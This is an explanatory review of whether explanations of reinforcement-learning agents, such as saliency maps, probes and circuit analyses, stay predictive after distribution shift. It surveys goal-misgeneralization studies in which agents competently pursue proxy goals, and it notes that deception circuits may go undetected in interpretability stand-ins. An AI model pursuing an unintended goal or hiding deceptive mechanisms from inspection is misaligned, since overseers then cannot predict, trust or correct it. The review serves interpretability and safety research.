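# Do explanations of an agent's behaviour stay valid after distribution shift?

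## What would it mean for an explanation to stay valid?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by rewarding it. The agent observes an environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new situation. This happens thousands or millions of times, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters why the agent chose a particular action. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify their methods.

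Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. In the common actor-critic design, the agent has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. Only training uses the critic, so deleting it from the finished agent would not change the agent's behaviour. Explaining a value estimate therefore does not by itself explain what the agent does. The actor and critic can even learn different goals, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found with a game agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

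A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an action or a value estimate. A saliency map overlays these scores on the game screen, brightest where the pixels contributed most.

A concept probe is a small classifier trained to detect a named concept, such as "coin ahead", from the network's internal activations, which are the numbers its hidden units produce while it processes an input. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the policy may not use it.

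A reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into named parts, such as "reach the exit" and "stay out of the lava", and compares the available actions on each part. The resulting explanation might be that going left makes slightly less progress toward the exit but is much safer.

Saliency maps and reward decompositions are usually local, meaning they explain one choice in one situation. A global explanation describes the whole policy. People easily infer a global explanation from local ones. For example, someone who sees the coin highlighted in thirty saliency maps will conclude that the agent seeks coins. That is a claim about every level the agent might encounter, but each map covers only one situation. Most problems with explanations after distribution shift begin with this inference.

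### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets later. The term covers a lot. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. They write the probability of a single step as a product:

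p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the environment, o is what the agent observes of it, a is the action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. Each factor has a generating function, and a shift is a change in at least one of these functions. The factor p(s) enters separately only at the start of an episode, because each later state follows from the one before. Wibowo and colleagues built a 30-by-30 grid to show the five possible changes one at a time. The grid has ten obstacles and one target, and the agent sees a small window around its position.

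| What changes | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 for a move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |
| Observation | The window shows the cells where they are | The window's contents slide by one cell along both axes |
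| Policy implementation | The agent picks actions from its exact outputs | The agent picks actions from rounded outputs |

The last row is less relevant to explaining behaviour in a shifted environment, because it changes the machinery that runs the policy rather than the environment. In the reward row, the agents in this grid kept learning after the shift, so a new reward could change their behaviour. A frozen agent that does not observe its reward will behave exactly as before when only the reward changes. An explanation that predicts its actions then remains as accurate as it was, but a reward decomposition may now be wrong about the reward those actions earn.

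In the taxonomy, anything fixed at the start of an episode counts as part of the starting state, including wall colours and the layout of the level. Moving a piece of cheese to another part of a maze before the episode begins is therefore a starting-state shift, just as moving the agent is.

Sorting shifts by type matters because robustness to one change is poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for agents that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. Agents trained with one method, PIE-G, succeeded about 86% of the time under training conditions, 60% after a severe change of colours, and 16% after a severe change of camera view. These figures measure only performance, but the same caution should apply to explanations. If a saliency map still makes sense after the colours change, that is no reason to trust it after the camera moves.

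Much of the research on generalization uses games with procedural generation, in which a seeded random process builds each level. A new seed gives a new arrangement of walls, platforms and enemies, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. In Procgen, a widely used suite of such games, agents play arcade-style levels from the pixels on the screen. Its creators drew training and test levels from the same distribution, which makes the test a mild one. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the coin will be there on every new level too. By the definition above, no shift has taken place, because a new seed changes none of the generating functions. Langosco and colleagues altered the games themselves, so that regularities which held on every training level stopped holding. Although the suite was designed to produce robust generalization, agents trained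 on it failed on the slightly modified versions. An explanation checked only on new seeds has therefore not been tested under distribution shift.

### Losing the goal and keeping the skill

An agent can fail after a shift in two different ways, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both with one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. During training, an expert partner visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the partner. When the researchers flip the agent's visual input upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. When they instead replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that takes a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles as skilfully as before, but it follows the anti-expert and accumulates penalties. It does this even though its input includes its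 past reward, which lets it observe the penalties.

The upside-down case is a loss of competence, whereas the anti-expert case is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The unintended goal, here "follow the partner", is a proxy goal that earned reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal. The reward in this example was not at fault, since the agent only ever earned it for the correct order.

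The two founding papers define "pursues a goal" differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a recorded path through the environment. The first is that something optimizing a reward function produced the path, and the second is that a "device", meaning a policy with no goal, produced it. The path's probability under each hypothesis is an average over many candidate reward functions or policies, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but the goal-directed hypothesis fits its paths better than the device hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities in a small gridworld. A policy that walked reliably to where the target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when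 its starting point moved. The computation is intractable for anything much larger, so in the games researchers name a plausible proxy goal and check whether the behaviour fits it.

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that it could achieve the goal after a little further tuning. If an agent walks past a coin because it cannot recognize coins in unfamiliar places, that may count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco's definition, but under Shah's it is a failure of capability unless brief tuning would fix it. Neither definition requires the network to contain anything like a represented goal. The "goal" is a summary of behaviour, so one can check a claim about an agent's goal by watching the agent.

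However, we have to watch the agent on the right levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the corner, so that "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". In the paper's terms, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than a chosen margin. The definition requires only one such policy because others may still reach the true goal by accident. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse heading for the corner may still run over it on the way, so an observer who sees the cheese disappear can't tell where the mouse was going. The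 most worrying shift is one where distinguishing levels are rare in training and common afterwards.

An agent can also pursue a goal more or less strongly. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent is rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and they learned to gather shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, though less consistently than an agent whose only goal was to collect shields. Nothing in the environment had been moved, but the longer episodes gave the agents time to destroy the monsters, which put them in situations they had rarely met in training.

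### Faithfulness, prediction and warning

Suppose the cheese was always in the corner during training, and every saliency map of the mouse highlighted the cheese. Then somebody moves the cheese to the middle of the maze. Whether the explanation "stays valid" can now mean three different things, which papers often conflate.

Whether an explanation stays valid can be a question about faithfulness. In the usual sense, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*). Here, the researcher recomputes the map in the new maze and asks whether it correctly describes what the network computes on that input. One check is to paint over the bright region and see whether the action changes. Faithfulness on familiar inputs does not guarantee faithfulness on others. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer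 for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a formal account of this possible gap for methods that describe a network's activations as combinations of learned features, and its test cases include a language model.

Whether an explanation stays valid can be a question about prediction. The researcher keeps the old maps, draws the natural conclusion that the mouse goes for the cheese, and asks whether the mouse does so in the new maze.

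A researcher can also ask whether a difference between the old and new maps is a sign that the agent is about to pursue the wrong goal. To serve as a warning, the maps must change when the goal goes wrong and stay the same after a harmless change, such as a new wall colour.

The answers can differ in nearly every combination. If the mouse heads for the empty corner and the new map highlights the corner, the map is faithful, the old prediction was wrong, and the change in the map was a warning. If the new map still highlights the cheese while the mouse walks past it, there is no warning, and the map may or may not be faithful, because the cheese could be slightly changing the action probabilities without ever determining the action. A carelessly made explanation can also predict correctly by luck. Some shifts give no warning at first. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on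 the left 70% of the time before the shift and 30% of the time after it, when its camera is also mirrored. The starting observations have the same distribution in both cases, so no explanation computed from them alone could reveal the shift until the agent moved.

Prediction matters because the people who ask for explanations are mostly deciding whether to use the agent somewhere new. A saliency map, however, describes one input, and if its maker claims nothing about other mazes, the agent's behaviour in them cannot refute it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats the move to a new setting as a matter of external validity, the connection between the setting of an evaluation and the setting of use. It recommends that regulators demand explicit boundaries for such claims, with evidence linking the tests to those boundaries. By that standard,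 an explanation limited to the training levels is acceptable if it states that limit.

### The case for judging explanations by their predictions

Several position papers from 2026 argue that the main test of an explanation should be whether it predicts behaviour under shift. They concern language models or neural networks in general, and offer more argument than measurement. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation checked only on the distribution that produced it can give an illusion of understanding. If it identifies a real mechanism, it should also predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts. Moving the cheese meets both conditions, since the agent can still run mazes and its route shows whether it is seeking the cheese or the corner. Turning the agent's view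 upside down tests no hypothesis about its goal, because the agent loses the competence to pursue one.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar position from a translation example. Suppose that in a model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might track profession or gender, and every training sentence fits both readings. The two readings make different predictions only for sentences unlike the training data, so those sentences are needed to tell which reading is right and whether there is a bias to correct. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three criteria. They rate probing highest, as reproducible and "maybe" falsifiable and predictive.

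*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of causal claims to account for why so many explanations go beyond their evidence. Observing that a probe can read "refusal" from a layer supports a claim of association. Changing the layer and seeing refusals change supports a claim about intervention, under the conditions tested. A claim about what would have happened on one particular input if that layer had been different is stronger still and needs further assumptions. In the paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were worded so that they could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Extending a claim to new conditions also needs its own assumptions, so a careful intervention showing that the cheese pixels steer the mouse on training levels establishes this only for those levels.

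A pragmatic school, represented by Neel Nanda and colleagues, asks less of explanations. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, this school would judge interpretability by whether it helps on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task and fail outside it. That seems right, and it means pragmatists also need to test under shift. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, which is that a fitted curve can predict well and explain nothing. Good prediction is therefore necessary for a trustworthy global explanation but not sufficient.

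### Putting a number on it

Predictive validity can be measured quite simply. The researcher first turns the explanation into a forecast, either of the agent's action at each step or of the goal it will reach, and writes the forecast down before running the agent on any shifted level. The agent, with its parameters frozen, then plays the shifted levels. If A(E) is the share of the explanation's forecasts that come true and A(B) the share for a baseline that does without the explanation, then

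predictive validity = A(E) − A(B).

A natural baseline is "the agent acts as it did in training". This must be defined in advance, because for the mouse it could mean "goes to the same place" or "goes to the same object", which is the question in dispute. Here it means the same place. Suppose the mouse plays 100 mazes with the cheese moved, and ends in the old corner in 80 of them and at the cheese in 20. The explanation "it goes for the cheese" has an accuracy of 0.20, against 0.80 for the baseline. Its predictive validity is therefore −0.60, and anyone relying on it would have predicted better with the baseline alone. The explanation "it goes for the corner" is mostly correct but has a predictive validity of zero, because it makes the same predictions as the baseline. If probing showed that the mouse turns aside for cheese only within a few cells of its path, and that rule correctly predicted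 95 of the 100 outcomes, its predictive validity would be 0.15.

The choice of what to count can distort the result. In a long corridor the next step is the same for every goal, so agreement on single actions will look high for any explanation. It is better to score only levels that distinguish the rival explanations, or only the junctions where they make different predictions.

Published experiments seldom take this form. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) comes close, but uses logical rules instead of attributions, probes or reward parts. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues trained two agents to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse and extracted rules from their behaviour, for example that an agent carrying nothing moves forward when a requested shelf lies just to the north. The rules' "activation rate", which measures how well they match what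 the agents do, rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The researchers then compared the rules from the small warehouse, an 11 by 10 grid with 32 shelves, with behaviour recorded in harder versions. Agreement generally fell, most of all in a larger warehouse with 80 shelves. In a second environment, two agents try to stay close to a goal landmark and to keep away an adversary that does not know which landmark is the goal. Agreement changed less there when the researchers varied the size of the area in which the landmarks could lie.

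The experiment has no such baseline, and the rate starts below 30%, so it has limited room to fall. The experiment isolates the explanation only to the extent that the same unchanged agents acted in every warehouse, since an agent retrained for the large one could break the old rules because its policy had changed. The breakdown by action is more informative than the average. The rules for loading a shelf kept a high rate in every version, while the rules for moving did worse. Veronese and colleagues note that an agent can replace one movement with others, since three left turns make a right, whereas loading has a single unambiguous result. Someone using these rules in the large warehouse would have had reason to rely on the loading rules and distrust the turning rules.

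## Why can an explanation that fits all of training fail afterwards?

An explanation of an agent can predict every action in training and fail as soon as the levels change, even if the person who made it made no mistake. A goal determines which action is best in each situation. If two goals make the same action best in every training situation, a competent agent behaves the same way in training whichever goal it has. An explanation that names either goal will therefore fit the training behaviour perfectly, and nobody can use that behaviour to find out which goal the agent has.

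A simple example is an agent in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts in cell 5 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It receives a reward for reaching a coin and a small penalty for each step, so reaching the coin sooner earns more. In every training level the coin is in cell 10, and the trained agent always moves right. One observer explains this behaviour as "it seeks the coin", and another as "it moves right".

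In training, the agent moves right in cells 5 to 9, as both explanations predict, so neither makes an error. After training, the coin is placed at random in one of the nine cells other than cell 5, and the agent still moves right. If the coin is in cells 6 to 10, both explanations predict the first move correctly. They differ only in the four levels where the coin is in cells 1 to 4. In those levels, "it seeks the coin" wrongly predicts a move to the left. That explanation therefore predicts the first move correctly in 5 of the 9 possible levels, while "it moves right" does so in all 9. Measured against the baseline "the agent acts as it did in training", the coin explanation has a predictive validity of 5/9 − 1, or about −0.44.

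More training data of the same kind would not have helped the first observer. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after seeing the record are

P(coin | record) / P(right | record) = [P(record | coin) / P(record | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

Both explanations give the record the same probability, so the fraction in the first square brackets equals 1 however many episodes the record contains. The observers therefore end with the odds they started with. For most people those odds probably favour the coin, since the designer put it there for the agent to find. Watching the agent explore early in training doesn't help, because if it strays into cell 3 while the coin is in cell 10, moving right still serves both goals.

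A level with the coin on the left would distinguish between these two explanations. But other explanations, such as "it goes to the nearest wall on the far side from cell 1", would still fit as well as "it moves right", and separating those would require a corridor of a different shape. Testing under shift eliminates a few explanations at a time and leaves those that nobody has yet found a way to tell apart.

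### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this argument a formal version. Their main interest is in training AI systems to report honestly what they know, but they first prove a result about goals in general. Let S be the set of distributions available in training, U the goal that the training reward expresses, and Ũ some other goal. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if

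Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

where Opt(U, σ) is the set of policies that achieve the most of U, on average, under distribution σ. The goal Ũ "substantially diverges" from U if, under at least one distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.

The corridor meets this definition only because each step carries a small penalty. Without the penalty, an agent that wandered left before fetching the coin would still be optimal for the coin goal but not for the goal of moving right, so the two sets would differ. The definition is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test for a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that every agent optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. The proof uses only that weaker condition.

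The proof uses a hypothetical agent that pursues Ũ optimally under every distribution. Because the environment is ambiguous, the agent's policies are also optimal for U under the training distributions. A training procedure that can return any agent that is optimal in training may therefore return this one. Under a distribution where the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ but performs very badly according to U, which is goal misgeneralization.

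Friedl and colleagues prove that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and they assume a procedure that does not favour any one of the agents that are optimal in training. Actual training adjusts a particular network by a particular method, which presumably makes some goals easier to learn than others. Someone who understood these tendencies well could prefer one explanation to another even though both fit the agent's behaviour in training.

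Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour in training may not determine what it will do after a shift. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent maximizes a known quantity and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions match the training environment exactly. In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The agent then treats new patients, whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the training data equally well. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 80% of the new patients and the second in 20%. Under the other, the rates are 40% and 80%. The agent's choice depends on which model it has learned, but its past behaviour is the same in both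 cases.

Bellot and colleagues also show how much an observer can still conclude. In the medical example, the difference the agent expects between the treatments' success rates could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The training data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range includes zero, so the observer still can't tell which treatment the agent will choose. The range narrows further if the agent's beliefs also match several other environments, in some problems enough to rule out an action.

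If the agent may have learned a proxy goal, the range widens again. If the agent's own measure agrees with a probability of at least 0.9 whenever treatment succeeds by the intended measure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. With no assumption linking the two measures, the range returns to −1 to 1, and the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choice after the shift. Predictions from behaviour therefore always depend on some assumption about how the agent's goal relates to its reward, and in an explanation such as "it seeks the coin", that assumption is unstated.

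### One training procedure, several goals

Experiments can test whether real training procedures favour one goal over another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. "It seeks lines" and "it seeks yellow things" both fit everything it did in training. They then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way. Training therefore seems to favour one goal here, and "it seeks yellow things" looks like the better explanation.

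Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case further and found that the better explanation was wrong for many agents. They simplified the maze to a fixed five-by-five grid without dead ends, which cut the processor time for training an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

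They measured competence separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random agent took 96. To calibrate preference, they made one object invisible and found that agents heading for the visible one still stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of levels.

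Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents went for the gem, as before, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. The explanation "it seeks yellow things" held after the first shift but failed for some agents after the second, even though the same training procedure had produced them all.

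The cause appears to be the way computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green grid, since both work equally well in training. An agent that relies on the green grid will go to a pure green line, because the line has the same values there as the yellow line from training. In the red grid, a pure green line has no brightness, which leaves the gem as the only candidate. Such an agent is responding to brightness in one grid, so "colour" and "shape" are the wrong terms for explaining what it cares about.

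This account is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Roughly half preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green line. If the channel explained everything, an agent's choice between the two lines should have predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, but it accounted for 56% of the variation, less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers could not say how it had learned the task.

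Larger batches of agents revealed rare cases. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Checking an explanation against a dozen retrained copies would probably have missed such an agent. The seed sets both the network's initial parameters and the levels it trains on, and the experiments do not separate their effects. Either way, Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that an explanation may be true of one trained network and false of another produced by the same procedure. They also note that their maze may be too simple for an agent to learn anything as general as a preference for colour or shape, so larger agents might differ.

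### What people conclude from watching an agent

If several explanations fit the training record, readers have to choose between them using their own expectations. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested how well people do this. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms, always starting it in the top-left room. Participants recruited online watched ten videos of the agent, then answered ten questions about what it would do when it started elsewhere. The videos are explanations by example, unlike attributions, probes or reward decompositions, but they are the plainest way to present training behaviour.

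One group watched randomly chosen videos of the agent starting in its usual room. A second group also watched it start there, but the researchers chose moments when it was most certain of its next action. For a third group, an exploring program moved the agent to a random reachable cell before the agent took over, so these participants saw it act in many different places.

In one task, participants saw the agent in an unfamiliar starting position, from which it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The two wrong videos showed a program that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the other task, different participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given position.

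| Videos the group watched | Picked the agent's real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random, usual starting room | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Most certain moments, usual starting room | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Varied positions | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

In the first task, people who saw only ordinary training behaviour did much worse than the 33% they would have got right by guessing. Frost and colleagues report anecdotally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. That assumption would lead people to choose the video of the successful agent. It also goes from local evidence to a global explanation, as the coin observer did in the corridor.

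The varied videos raised scores by a statistically significant amount, but only to about the level of guessing. They also included the room where the test took place, so this group had less to extrapolate. With ten people per group, the exact percentages deserve little weight. In the second task, the differences between the groups were not significant. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, answering "fail" every time would have scored about 75%, better than any group.

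The study is also limited because the participants were not experts, the world was very simple, and the agent lost its competence after the shift instead of pursuing a different goal. Developers with time to study an agent might do better. Still, the first task directly measures how well an explanation helps people predict behaviour after a shift, and the training videos made their predictions worse.

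### Does looking inside the network help?

The argument so far concerns only behaviour, so in principle it does not apply when we can also inspect a network's internals. Parameters and activations contain more information than behaviour does, because two networks that behave identically in training can differ inside. If no chain of connections in the corridor agent leads from the coin's part of the input to the output, the agent cannot be seeking the coin, and we can establish this without testing it on a new level. Friedl and colleagues accordingly restrict their main theorem to training that depends only on behaviour, and leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work.

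In practice, explanations of a network's internals tend to have the same ambiguity. Researchers usually find these explanations by running the network on a set of inputs and looking for a simpler description that matches what happens inside it, and seldom by reading them directly off the parameters. Two such descriptions can agree on every input in the set and disagree on others.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many descriptions can fit the same network. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (subsets of units and connections that run from input to output) that each reproduced the network's output perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations of which logical operations its units perform.

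They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that could implement them. They tested each match causally, by checking whether changing an internal state of the network altered the output exactly as the corresponding change in the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed perfectly. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

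Having many incompatible explanations may not harm prediction. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added. An explanation that is right about all four has no other logical case to get wrong, so thousands of incompatible explanations can all predict perfectly. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. But an agent in a game meets only a small fraction of its possible inputs during training. Explanations that agree on those inputs may well give different predictions for the rest, and then the choice between them matters.

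Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits extracted from different inputs for the same task can look different and still implement the same computation, in which case the variety is harmless. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can be unfaithful on another variant and share few connections with the circuits found there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the concern that a variable located inside a network may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, a problem that more powerful search tools make worse because they can overfit. The paper suggests that cases where the network has learned a real algorithm that treats an open-ended range of inputs in the same way are more promising,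 since such an algorithm could guide predictions about new inputs.

### Simplified copies that stop matching

Researchers often try to understand a network by reducing its activations to a few dimensions and interpreting those. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of explanation by running the reduced network and comparing its predictions with the original's. If the reduction captures how the network works, their predictions should still match on unfamiliar inputs.

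The researchers first studied a small language model that had learned to close brackets. It read strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening one. The model's attention mechanism compares lists of numbers, called keys and queries, to determine which earlier positions matter for the next prediction. The researchers simplified the part of this mechanism that finds the matching opening bracket.

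A simplified copy of a model, with keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. An observer who trusted the copy would have expected the original to fail on strings that it handled correctly. The analysis suggests that the copy kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for harder strings.

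Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the model look more robust than it was. Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns. But it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Like "it seeks yellow things", this explanation passed one test of generalization before failing another.

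The researchers trained a larger model to predict the next character in Java functions. They then made copies of it, each with one attention head (a component of the attention mechanism) simplified, and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. On this task, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gap was smaller for blank space and common keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are usually enough to predict them. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java code.

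Friedman and colleagues offer two possible causes. One is that they computed the reduced dimensions from training examples, so including unfamiliar examples might have helped. The other is that a feature can matter a great deal for generalization while accounting for little of the variation in the activations. A method that keeps only the largest variation will drop such a feature even if unfamiliar examples are included. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Interpretations often cover whole circuits, and the researchers suspect the errors could be larger there.

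In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this same difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Many current methods study a more interpretable stand-in for the network, such as one that rebuilds its activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so the stand-in may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who search a stand-in for circuits that produce deception and find none. The original may still have such circuits, so in a safety-critical setting this result is far from a guarantee.

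One suggested remedy is to intervene on matching parts of both networks and check that the effects agree. This gives stronger evidence than comparing outputs, but Méloux and colleagues' two XOR algorithms both passed a test of this kind. Like any intervention, it also shows agreement only on the inputs tested. Evidence from inside the network may still narrow the possibilities enough to predict which goal an agent will pursue, but showing this requires experiments that make the prediction before the shift.

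## Do feature attributions still show what drives the agent?

Feature attributions can reveal a difference between agents that behave alike in training. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents to imitate an expert player in three Atari games. For some agents, a few pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely move. For the others, the same pixels held random values. By the end of training, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups, because the first group's maps were bright at the hint pixels. The researchers also asked 31 students to compare one agent from each group. With the maps, 58% correctly picked the agent without useful hints as the more robust one, up from 35% without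 the maps.

Anyone who had seen those maps would expect the first group to play badly without the hints. Greydanus and colleagues did not report testing this, and they knew in advance which pixels to look at. Usually people don't know which feature an agent relies on and have to form a hypothesis from the maps. How far they can trust that hypothesis in a new environment depends partly on how the method computes its scores.

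### How the scores are computed

Every attribution method starts with one output of the network, such as the score for an action or the critic's estimate of value. Call it f(s), where s is the input, and let sᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The simplest score for that pixel is the gradient

∂f(s)/∂sᵢ

which is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. It is quick to compute but covers only tiny changes. A large gradient at the coin shows that a slightly brighter coin would alter the output. People who read the map usually want to know what would happen if the coin were somewhere else, and that would change many pixels by a lot. Greydanus and colleagues add that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images.

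Occlusion makes a larger change. It covers one region of the image and measures how much the output moves. Greydanus and colleagues blur the region, because a grey square would add edges and colour that were not there before. If I is the frame, B a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades around it, then the altered frame and the region's score are

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · B

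S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of action scores that the network converts into probabilities. The same formula with the value estimate in place of u gives a map for the critic. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods of this type, which differ in whether they cover patches, blur them or apply random masks. Each choice runs the network on different altered frames, so each can produce a different map.

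The formula for S can also overstate a region's importance. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between the action scores, so if a blur raised every score by the same amount, the region would look important even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the features of the input, and the payoff is the probability of an action. Imagine that the agent learns the features one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the probability at the moment when the agent learns i:

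φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in C. The difficulty is v(C), because a policy needs a complete input. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, fill the gap with an average over states that the agent visits:

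v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(s′, a)

Here π(s′, a) is the probability of action a in state s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in s′ among states that share the known feature values.

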